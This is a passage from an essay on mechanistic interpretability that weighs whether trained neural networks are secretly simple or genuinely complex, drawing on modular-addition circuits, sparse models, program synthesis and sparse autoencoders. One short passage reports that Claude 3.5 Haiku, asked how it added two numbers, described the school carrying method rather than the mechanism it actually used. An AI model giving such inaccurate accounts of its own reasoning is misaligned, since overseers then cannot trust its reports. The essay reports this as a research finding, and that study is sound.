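*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) puts the trade-off between simplicity and error into mathematical form. For a model $f$, it defines the smallest error that an explanation of at most $k$ bits can have as

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g),$$

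where $g$ is the explanation and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far its outputs are from the model's. Rao proves that an explanation has to be as complex as $f$ to match it perfectly. Any explanation that is simpler by more than a small constant must be wrong for at least one input.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be a program for the same function, so the function couldn't be more complex than the explanation. $K(f)$ is the length of the function's shortest program, not the size of the network. For example, the absolute-value network with a million useless neurons has an exact explanation four words long. Someone who believes that a large network has hidden simplicity can therefore accept the theorem and reply that $K(f)$ is small.

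The theorem also doesn't show that the error is large. Rao's general bound applies to the worst-case error. If an explanation of a model that approves or rejects loans is wrong about one applicant in a billion, the explanation's worst-case error is as large as possible, but its average error is negligible. When outputs can vary continuously, the bound falls to zero, because the explanation might be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount.

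Rao derives a trilemma in which regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error all at once. They could limit the complexity of models, tolerate some error or give up on explanations that people can follow. The argument assumes that capable models are more complex than any explanation people can understand, which is the point in dispute, and it requires a stronger bound on the error than the theorem provides. It also counts every function with a short program as interpretable, including perfect play in Go.

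A narrower question can have a much shorter explanation. Suppose a model's outputs for any two inputs differ by at most twice the distance between those inputs. Then a single number, the output at a given input, predicts the output at every input within 0.01 of it, with an error of at most 0.02. A loan applicant who wants to know about small changes to one application may therefore need only a short explanation, even if the whole model is hard to describe.

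The trade-off is clearest for a function with no pattern at all. Suppose a model takes the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and returns yes or no, and that someone chose every one of its 1,048,576 outputs by flipping a coin. Rao states that, for nearly all such functions, an explanation will be wrong at least a quarter of the time unless it is almost as long as the complete list of outputs. His proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of that length, and the full claim is false. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give results from which we can calculate how long an explanation has to be:

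| Outputs predicted correctly | Approximate length of explanation |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | almost nothing |
| 75% | 198,000 bits |
| 89% | 524,000 bits |
| 99% | 964,000 bits |
| 100% | 1,049,000 bits |

An explanation half the full length is enough to get 89% of the outputs right, even if it reveals nothing about the function. Writing it is like choosing the list that happens to fit best from a ready-made catalogue. A good accuracy score therefore doesn't always mean that an explanation captures a pattern, particularly if the explanation is long.

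The curves for trained networks may look quite different from those for random functions. Rao argues that adding detail to an explanation eventually brings diminishing returns, but his theorem guarantees this only beyond some length. That length may be the length of a perfect explanation, which has no error left to remove. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that for individual objects the curve can take "roughly every shape".

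For example, a short program with a secret key can generate a million bits that look like coin flips. An explanation too short to contain both the program and the key will predict the bits little better than guessing, while one that contains both will predict them exactly. If a network were like this, partial explanations would keep failing until someone found the whole answer, so their failure would be weak evidence against hidden simplicity. If the network were more like the random function, each improvement in accuracy would require a much longer explanation. Researchers can't calculate the true curve of error against explanation length for a large network, but the error of any explanation they test is an upper bound on the lowest possible error at that length.

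## Are trained networks simpler than they look?

A short and nearly error-free explanation of a network would show that the network is simpler than it looks. Researchers have found such explanations for a few small networks, and some expect that they exist for larger networks too.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and his colleagues have built on that expectation with software that turns trained networks into short programs. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025. He wants "to fully understand how neural networks work", and he hopes that rigorous study of small models will reveal "recurring motifs" that make bigger ones easier to understand. He thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. But he admits that full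 understanding "might not even be possible".

### Symmetries, algorithms and parts

A network could be simple because it has a symmetry, because it runs a short algorithm, or because it consists of a few kinds of part used many times. It may be simple in one of these ways but not another.

A symmetry means that many different lists of weights do the same job in the same way, as with the doubled and halved weights in the absolute-value network. Training starts from random weights, so it ends at a more or less random member of a large family of equivalent networks, which can hide how simple the network's method is. In *Opening the AI black box*, a paper from Tegmark's group, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to read a list of numbers and return, at each step, the sum of the last five. Their software translated the network into a program that updated five variables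 using constants such as 190, 472 and 480. Nobody could have guessed the program's purpose by reading it. When the software converted the network into the simplest member of its family before translating it, the resulting program just stored the last five numbers and added them up.

Exploiting a network's symmetries or finding reusable parts in it doesn't guarantee a short algorithm. A network that has memorised a phone book has symmetries, but even its simplest version still contains the phone book. The arrangement of reusable parts may also take a long time to describe, just as knowing the 26 letters used in every English novel isn't enough to work out the plot of one.

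### A clock with 113 hours

The best-known example of a network that learned a short algorithm is the one that does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network was a small transformer, the design behind most language models, with more than 200,000 weights. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

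It works like a hand turning on a clock face with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0 to 112. Turning the hand from 0 to 50 takes 159.3 degrees, and turning it from 0 to 80 takes 254.9 degrees. Doing both takes 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, so the hand stops at 17. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so there is no need to subtract 113 from the sum.

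The network has no hand to turn, so it stores each number as a pair of coordinates on the circle, a cosine and a sine. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles for the two inputs, a formula from school trigonometry gives the first coordinate of their sum:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

For 50 and 80 this is

$$(-0.935)(-0.261)-(0.354)(-0.965)\approx 0.59,$$

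which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how closely its position on the clock matches the position it has calculated. With a single hand this would barely work. The right answer, 17, would score 1, but 16 and 18 would both score about 0.998. The network avoids the problem by using five hands that move at different speeds. When the number goes up by one, they advance by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks. It adds up their scores:

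$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

If all five hands count equally, 17 scores 5. For every other answer, the hands' scores differ and partly cancel. The numbers next to 17 score about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6. In the trained network, some hands count for more than others. Each hand's score rises and falls as a wave, which is why the method involves Fourier transforms.

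Nanda and colleagues checked that the network does this. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single hand. Removing any one of the five hands from the output made the answers much worse. Removing everything except the five hands reduced the loss by 70%, so the hands alone gave slightly better answers than the full network. Unlike the story about squares and square roots, this account matches the steps inside the network as well as its answers.

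This network is a very good example of hidden simplicity, because a one-line formula can replace more than 200,000 numbers with little loss. But the network does only one thing, and Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many circuits to solve much harder problems.

### Clocks, pizzas and proofs

Later researchers found that networks don't all add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Tegmark and colleagues named the method above the Clock and described another, the Pizza. A network using the Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 50 and 80, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 207.1 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 414.2 degrees, which again corresponds to 17. The method works badly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock,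 because the halfway point is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Hands moving at other speeds can make up for this. Which method a network learns depends partly on its design and training settings.

An explanation of one network may be wrong about another that gives the same answers, which could count against hidden simplicity. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers the known methods. According to a later paper on multiplication, this algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, an ancient result for identifying a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In the network, each hand narrows down the answer, and the hands together single it out. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on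 Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds a similar method, also based on waves and trigonometric formulas, in a very different kind of network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

The abstract algorithm is shorter than a list of the methods it covers, but it describes any one network in less detail. Someone who wants to know what a particular network does with 50 and 80 still has to find out whether it takes a halfway point.

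*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter way to test an explanation. For example, a network might be trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Someone could prove its accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove its accuracy with much less calculation, by showing that it must answer whole groups of inputs correctly. A shorter proof therefore shows that the explanation has captured more of the network's structure.

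Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving the accuracy of small networks that pick the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations that matched the network more closely led to better guarantees. But a trained network also contains small errors that follow no pattern. A short proof can't cover each error separately, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up, and the guarantee weakens quickly. This happened even in networks that only find the largest number, so it is likely to be a serious problem in larger ones.

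### Networks rewritten as programs

The program that adds the last five numbers was for one of 62 small tasks. For each task, Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest network that got every test answer right, then used their software to turn it into a Python program that also had to get every answer right. The software succeeded on 32 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. The software solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

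One of the networks had learned to add binary numbers column by column with a carry, as schoolchildren add decimals. The researchers used a proof-checking tool to verify that the extracted program adds any binary numbers correctly, including those never tested. Tegmark and Omohundro argue for guarantees like this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that people can be sure of controlling very powerful AI only if they can prove that it meets human requirements, and they expect mechanistic interpretability to help.

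The software could extract addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, and binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, although any programmer could write a short program for each of these tasks. Michaud and colleagues found that the two main causes of failure were noise inside the networks and networks that stored information as continuous quantities instead of the whole numbers or bits the software required. They think many of the failures were near misses. So a failure to find a short program may be the fault of the search, as the asymmetry in Kolmogorov complexity would suggest. The successes are also limited, because the researchers had discarded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and none of the tasks resembles writing a paragraph.

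Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, took the idea to real language models. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. For each word in a text, a head assigns every earlier word a share that determines how much information to take from it. Hayes and colleagues showed another language model examples of a head's shares and asked it to write a Python program that predicts them from the text alone. They scored a program's shares $\hat{A}$ against the true shares $A$ with

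$$\frac{\sum\min(A,\hat{A})}{\sum\max(A,\hat{A})}.$$

If a head gives two words shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%.

Obtaining 1,664 programs, one for every attention head in four models, cost about $150. For nearly 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one written for a different head. This is evidence of reusable parts, although picking the best of hundreds of programs would improve the scores a little anyway.

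They then replaced heads in the models with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15 nats. Replacing less than a tenth of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, so the match between program and head clearly matters.

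Still, many of the heads that are easiest to imitate take nearly everything from the first word of the text, whatever that word is, and a model can do almost as well without them. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The programs also predict only where a head takes information from. They don't cover what information it moves or what the neurons between the attention layers do with it, and these steps involve most of a transformer's weights.

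Hayes and colleagues report that larger models were easier to fit, which would be encouraging if it held up. But they give GPT-2's average score as 69% in one place and 61% in another, and they describe the matches in Llama-3B, their largest model, as moderate compared with GPT-2's. Mistral Large 4 is also about 350 times the size of Llama-3B.

### Does training favour simple functions?

Besides the evidence from taking individual networks apart, there is a general argument that trained networks should be simple. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the world follows regular patterns, which training data inherit. A network that only memorised its training data would do badly on new cases, so one that does well on them must have captured some of the patterns and can therefore be compressed.

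Experiments on tiny networks suggest that they have a strong bias in this direction. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, and so

$$2^{128}\approx 3.4\times10^{38}$$

possible functions. If all of these were equally likely, a person could set the weights at random ten billion times and almost certainly never see the same function twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again, and they tended to be the ones whose lists of outputs a compression program could shorten most.

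Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), explain why neural networks' bias towards simple functions matters. Each extra bit of description length roughly doubles the number of available functions, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. A learner with no preference among the functions that fit its training data would almost always pick a complicated one and get new cases wrong. The researchers found that the bias is strong enough to cancel this growth in the number of functions. When they changed the networks' settings to weaken the bias, the networks did worse on new cases of simple functions.

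We can also watch a network move from a complicated method to a simpler one. Nanda and colleagues found that within about 1,400 passes through the training data, their adding network had memorised the examples but failed on other pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it built up the Clock method, but its answers to new pairs hardly improved. By about pass 14,000, it had dropped the memorised answers and could add almost any pair correctly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, caused the switch. Without it or something like it, the network never switched. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised method disappeared because it was more complex and weight decay didn't favour it.

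Training tends to find one of the simpler functions that fit the data, but for a language model, even the simplest of these may be extremely complex. A network biased toward simplicity would still have to store facts like those about balloons that Lillicrap and Kording describe. The experiments with random weights also concern only the function a network computes, which may not reveal the steps the network uses to compute it.

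### Building the simplicity in

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models to be easier to analyze. The models learned to predict Python code, and after each training step the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

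The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss on the task below a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The clearest example is a circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark for a piece of text in Python, which must match the opening mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. A person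 can follow this nearly as easily as the absolute-value network.

In another task, the model has to determine whether a list is inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model miss the outer bracket, which it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the model, because they predicted a mistake that they hadn't seen and that nobody would expect from the task alone.

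*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

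The circuits are also less tidy than the quotation-mark example suggests. The researchers studied three in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the model.

The results may not apply to ordinary networks. If a sparse model predicts Python as well as an ordinary one, there is a simpler way to make those predictions, but the ordinary model may not use it. Gao and colleagues are interested in the idea that ordinary networks are compressed versions of much larger sparse ones, with many features packed into the same neurons. If that is right, training a sparse network amounts to unpacking an ordinary one.

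They made a first attempt to check this by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. Translating this change into the ordinary model made that model much more likely to end the text with a single mark. A second test, on colons at the ends of lines, had a smaller effect. Two examples in a model with four layers are weak evidence, but the method could in principle show whether the two kinds of model work in the same way.

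### What believers have to accept

The most obvious weakness of the hidden-simplicity hypothesis is that all its successes so far are on small problems. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

Gao says the field is improving quickly. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models that are easier to interpret. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise for explanations. He sees this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure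 progress, but it also shows how far the field still has to go.

One commenter on Gao's post argued that no one could fully understand AI systems because they inherit more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Gao might reply that people only need to look up the details relevant to a particular question. The commenter's response was that to be certain of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing else in the network interferes with it, which would require dealing with all the detail. This is a strong objection if the goal is certainty. Gross and colleagues ran into a small version of the problem when patternless errors weakened their proofs. The objection is weaker if an explanation only has to be usually right, although the commenter doubts that such an explanation would deserve to be called ambitious.

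The hypothesis also implies that language and vision have fairly short theories, which people failed to find in decades of trying. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using six rules of grammar and 250 words. Researchers added more rules for decades but never produced anything close to a modern language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks now do many things that no human knows how to program directly, from folding proteins to playing Go at a superhuman level. If short programs for these abilities exist, it seems strange that nobody wrote one.

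No one has yet extracted from a network a readable program for something that people had tried and failed to program themselves. Michaud and colleagues hope that software like theirs will discover entirely new algorithms. Those who think trained networks are simpler than they look can argue that short programs may be hard to find even if they are easy to understand afterwards. Few people asked to write a program for adding modulo 113 would have thought of five clock hands, but most can follow the method once someone explains it. However, people already had a good way to do this addition, and the network only found a stranger one.

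It is more plausible that the theories are short only in comparison with the networks. The imagined 300-kilobyte manual, for example, would be far longer than six rules and a word list. On this version of the hypothesis, the early researchers failed because their theories were too short. Accepting it means giving up the hope that one elegant idea will explain a network.

A network's description might also be short only in terms that people don't use. Multiplication modulo 113 shows how this could happen. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta et al., 2024) reported that a network trained on multiplication used waves of every frequency, which looked messy compared with the five frequencies used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that it looked messy only because the numbers were in the wrong order.

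Discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Starting with 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on, until every number from 1 to 112 has appeared once. A number's discrete logarithm is how many multiplications it took to get there, so the logarithm of 9 is 2, that of 27 is 3 and that of 17 is 5. Adding the logarithms of 9 and 27 gives 5, the logarithm of 17. Multiplying them directly gives the same answer, because 9 × 27 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17.

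When Nguyen put the numbers in order of their labels, the network's representation of them was mostly a mixture of just four waves. Of the 512 neurons, 496 closely followed a single wave, while none did in the ordinary order. The network was using the Clock method on the labels. Nguyen found the same mechanism with nine other prime numbers, and in about 80% of networks trained on 113 from different random starting weights.

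This is encouraging for those who believe in hidden simplicity, since the network had looked complicated only because researchers were describing it in the wrong terms. The right terms took one paragraph to explain, so even unfamiliar terms may be quick to learn. But Nguyen already knew which terms to try. Fourier analysis and discrete logarithms are both around two centuries old, and a mathematician who sees a multiplication table modulo 113 will think of discrete logarithms almost at once. No one knows what the corresponding ideas would be for a network trained on language, or whether anyone has thought of them yet.

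## Are trained networks genuinely complex?

The genuine-complexity hypothesis is that nobody has found the ideas that would make a language model simple because no such ideas exist. Its supporters mean different things by complexity. Some think that a network contains a vast number of facts, each simple, like the entries in a phone book. Others think that its parts interact so much that studying any one part alone explains little. The most radical claim is that the only way to find out what a network will do is to run it.

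A system can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another. One example is a lamp that lights when an odd number of its 20 switches are on. Someone who knows the positions of 19 switches still cannot tell whether the lamp is lit, so no switch explains anything about the lamp's state on its own. But the rule for the whole lamp fits in one sentence, so interaction between parts does not by itself rule out a short description.

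A system with no shortcut for predicting it can also have a very short description. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has long studied Rule 30, in which each row of black and white cells determines the row below it. A cell is black if exactly one of these is true: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no pattern that anyone has found. Nobody knows how to get its colour at step one billion without doing more or less all the computation for the earlier steps. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible either, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for an answer. A network of this kind, like perfect play in Go, would be simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but that would not make it easier to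 predict.

### Seventy years of losing to computation

The best-known case that minds hold more than anyone can summarise is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Over seventy years of AI research, Sutton writes, researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and kept losing to people who used less knowledge and more computation. The machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than a human understanding of the game. Methods that used more computation and less human knowledge later won in speech recognition and computer vision too, through learning instead of search.

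Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because these belong to an endlessly complex outside world. He wanted researchers to build only the methods that let a machine capture that complexity itself.

Sutton was giving advice about what to build into a machine, though, and what people can learn by examining one is a separate question.

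Complexity of this kind is also the easiest to work with. A phone book has no underlying theory, yet anyone can look up a number in it. Similarly, researchers with a good catalogue of what a network contains could answer many questions about it, even if they never completed the catalogue.

### Weather, brains and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott don't expect a catalogue of a network's parts to explain how it works. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare networks to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. The effect of one component therefore depends on what the others are doing. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules. People can't explain all their own choices, and drivers often don't know why they picked one of two similar parking spaces.

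Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain a model that takes up terabytes in about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, engineers probably wouldn't have needed such a big model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if people could use simple rules to tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, they would have solved the problem "ages ago".

This is a good argument that a paragraph couldn't explain a trained network, but few people who hope for hidden simplicity expect an explanation that short. A 300-kilobyte manual would be hundreds of times longer than a paragraph, and readers could learn it a chapter at a time.

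Their better argument is that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases, in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary of the model's main features leaves those cases out, and they are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that seemed promising at first but had disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most strongly to other kinds when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts did worse, so other parts must have been involved. These failures could mean that networks have no simple parts, or that the tools were poor.

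Models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts do, but it may count against their argument. If every part depended closely on the others, we would expect removing a layer to do serious damage, so it looks more as if networks contain redundant parts.

Redundant components also make a network harder to understand. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models with many separate clusters of components that all do the same thing. If either of two clusters can produce the right answer, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Researchers have also switched off part of a model and seen other parts change to perform its function. The magazine also reports that models sometimes use different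 procedures for slight variations of the same task, for no apparent reason.

### A wall of whatever stones were lying around

Wolfram argues in his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training tends to produce computationally irreducible processes. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than running it, as seems to be true of Rule 30.

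Wolfram replaced the neural network with a grid of black and white cells in which each cell, at each step, follows one of two rules. To train the grid, he switched the rule at randomly chosen positions, one at a time, and kept each change unless it made the result worse. In one experiment, the pattern that grew from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps. Training easily found solutions, which differed from run to run. A few were simple, but most were intricate patterns that seemed to work by luck.

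A person can solve the same problem with one well-placed change. Under one of Wolfram's two rules, a lone black cell stays black forever, and under the other it turns white. The person can use the first rule everywhere except at the cell's position on the step when the pattern should end. Wolfram observes that training normally misses this solution. The task was easy, and the complexity came from how training searched for an answer.

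He compares a trained system to a wall that someone builds by fitting together whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones. Anyone can trace each step of the system's computation, but in his view there is usually no general account of why it works. He thinks machine learning can't be powerful without this limitation, because forcing it to be understandable would cut it off from most of what computation can do.

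There are reasons to doubt that Wolfram's conclusion applies to large networks. His systems are tiny, he trained most of them by random changes, and nothing in the training favoured simple solutions. By contrast, the network that learned clock arithmetic was trained with weight decay, and it replaced its memorised answers with a short method. Wolfram also relies largely on pictures of the computation, in which he sees no mechanism. The network that multiplied modulo 113 looked messy too, until Nguyen put the numbers in a better order.

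A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, which limits how long a calculation it can do per token. Wolfram says that machine learning typically can't carry out all the steps of an irreducible computation it is given as a task.

However, Wolfram says irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, as they do for the pressure and temperature of a gas. He expects large networks to have such pockets, and smooth training curves may be one sign of them. He doesn't know whether we can use any of them to explain how a network processes information.

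### Organs without a theory of the body

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the people who started mechanistic interpretability, has suggested that machine learning is elegant in the way biology is, not in the way physics is. Like evolution, training is a simple process that produces intricate results. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and his colleagues compared their work to the first studies of living things under a microscope. One of their examples was a car detector inside an image classifier. It combines earlier detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, looking for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

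Complexity is much less discouraging if people can understand a network one part at a time, as they can the body. No short theory explains how the whole body works, but a doctor can understand how the heart pumps blood without knowing much about the liver. Even if networks can be understood this way, a whole network may be more than anyone can learn.

The comparison helps only if a network has something like organs. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treats superposition as the first problem to solve and the size of the largest models as the next.

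Biology also has less encouraging examples. In 1986 scientists published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but decades later they still can't fully explain its behaviour from that map. People who study artificial networks have some large advantages, because they can record every activation, change any connection and repeat an experiment exactly.

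### Three accounts of addition

Arithmetic is a good test of these ideas because everyone knows a short method that a network could use. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in several language models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They located the parts that affect the answers to short arithmetic problems and found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough to account for most of the models' performance on them. Then they checked which problems each of these neurons responded to.

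Researchers found that a model does arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to a number's remainder or to a pattern in its digits. Each rule is too crude to give the answer, but several together can. For example, if a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raised those of answers below 165, only 158 would get all three boosts. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules matched a problem, the model did much worse on it than when they switched off the same number of other neurons.

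This sounds like a small version of Sutton's endless list. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models of similar size store numbers along a spiral, with one part that grows with the number and others that move in circles. They argue that the models add by a version of the Clock method. The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to a remainder is roughly what we would expect to see at one position of a clock hand, so a clear method might look like a bag of rules when we study one neuron at a time.

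*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a mechanism of intermediate complexity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the model estimates the rough size of the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95. A person can follow this method easily, although it isn't the one children learn at school. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one instead.

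### A quarter of the prompts

In Anthropic's study "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", researchers replaced some of the model's internal parts with 30 million features to make its computation easier to follow. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped it produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

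Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic said at the time that it took a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each of the 30 million features in the catalogue, eight hours a day, would need about 86 years, without looking at how any of them interact.

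The method's failure on three out of four prompts is a problem for anyone who expects a tidy account of the whole model. But this figure describes only one method, on prompts its inventors chose, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the model is simple and the rest isn't. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads take information from one word rather than another, which matters most on some prompts.

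Sparse autoencoders leave something out too. Researchers measure how much of the activations $x$ they account for with

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's version of the activations and $\bar{x}$ is their average. A score of 1 means a perfect copy. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. All of them scored at least 0.65, so as much as 35% of the variation was missing.

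The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce affects the model's predictions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features and ran the rest of the model on the reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

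If the remainder consists of rare features, larger autoencoders should gradually find them, and to some extent they do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. That would fit the phone-book version of complexity. But the team also says that the error "shows no signs of going away". Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger autoencoders mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones. So some of the remainder may not consist of separate features, or may consist of features that don't combine by simple addition.

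### Two ways to draw a skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that do exactly the same thing but were produced in different ways. Each network draws a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site bred variations of them, without a target picture. The researchers then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures, including a skull and a butterfly.

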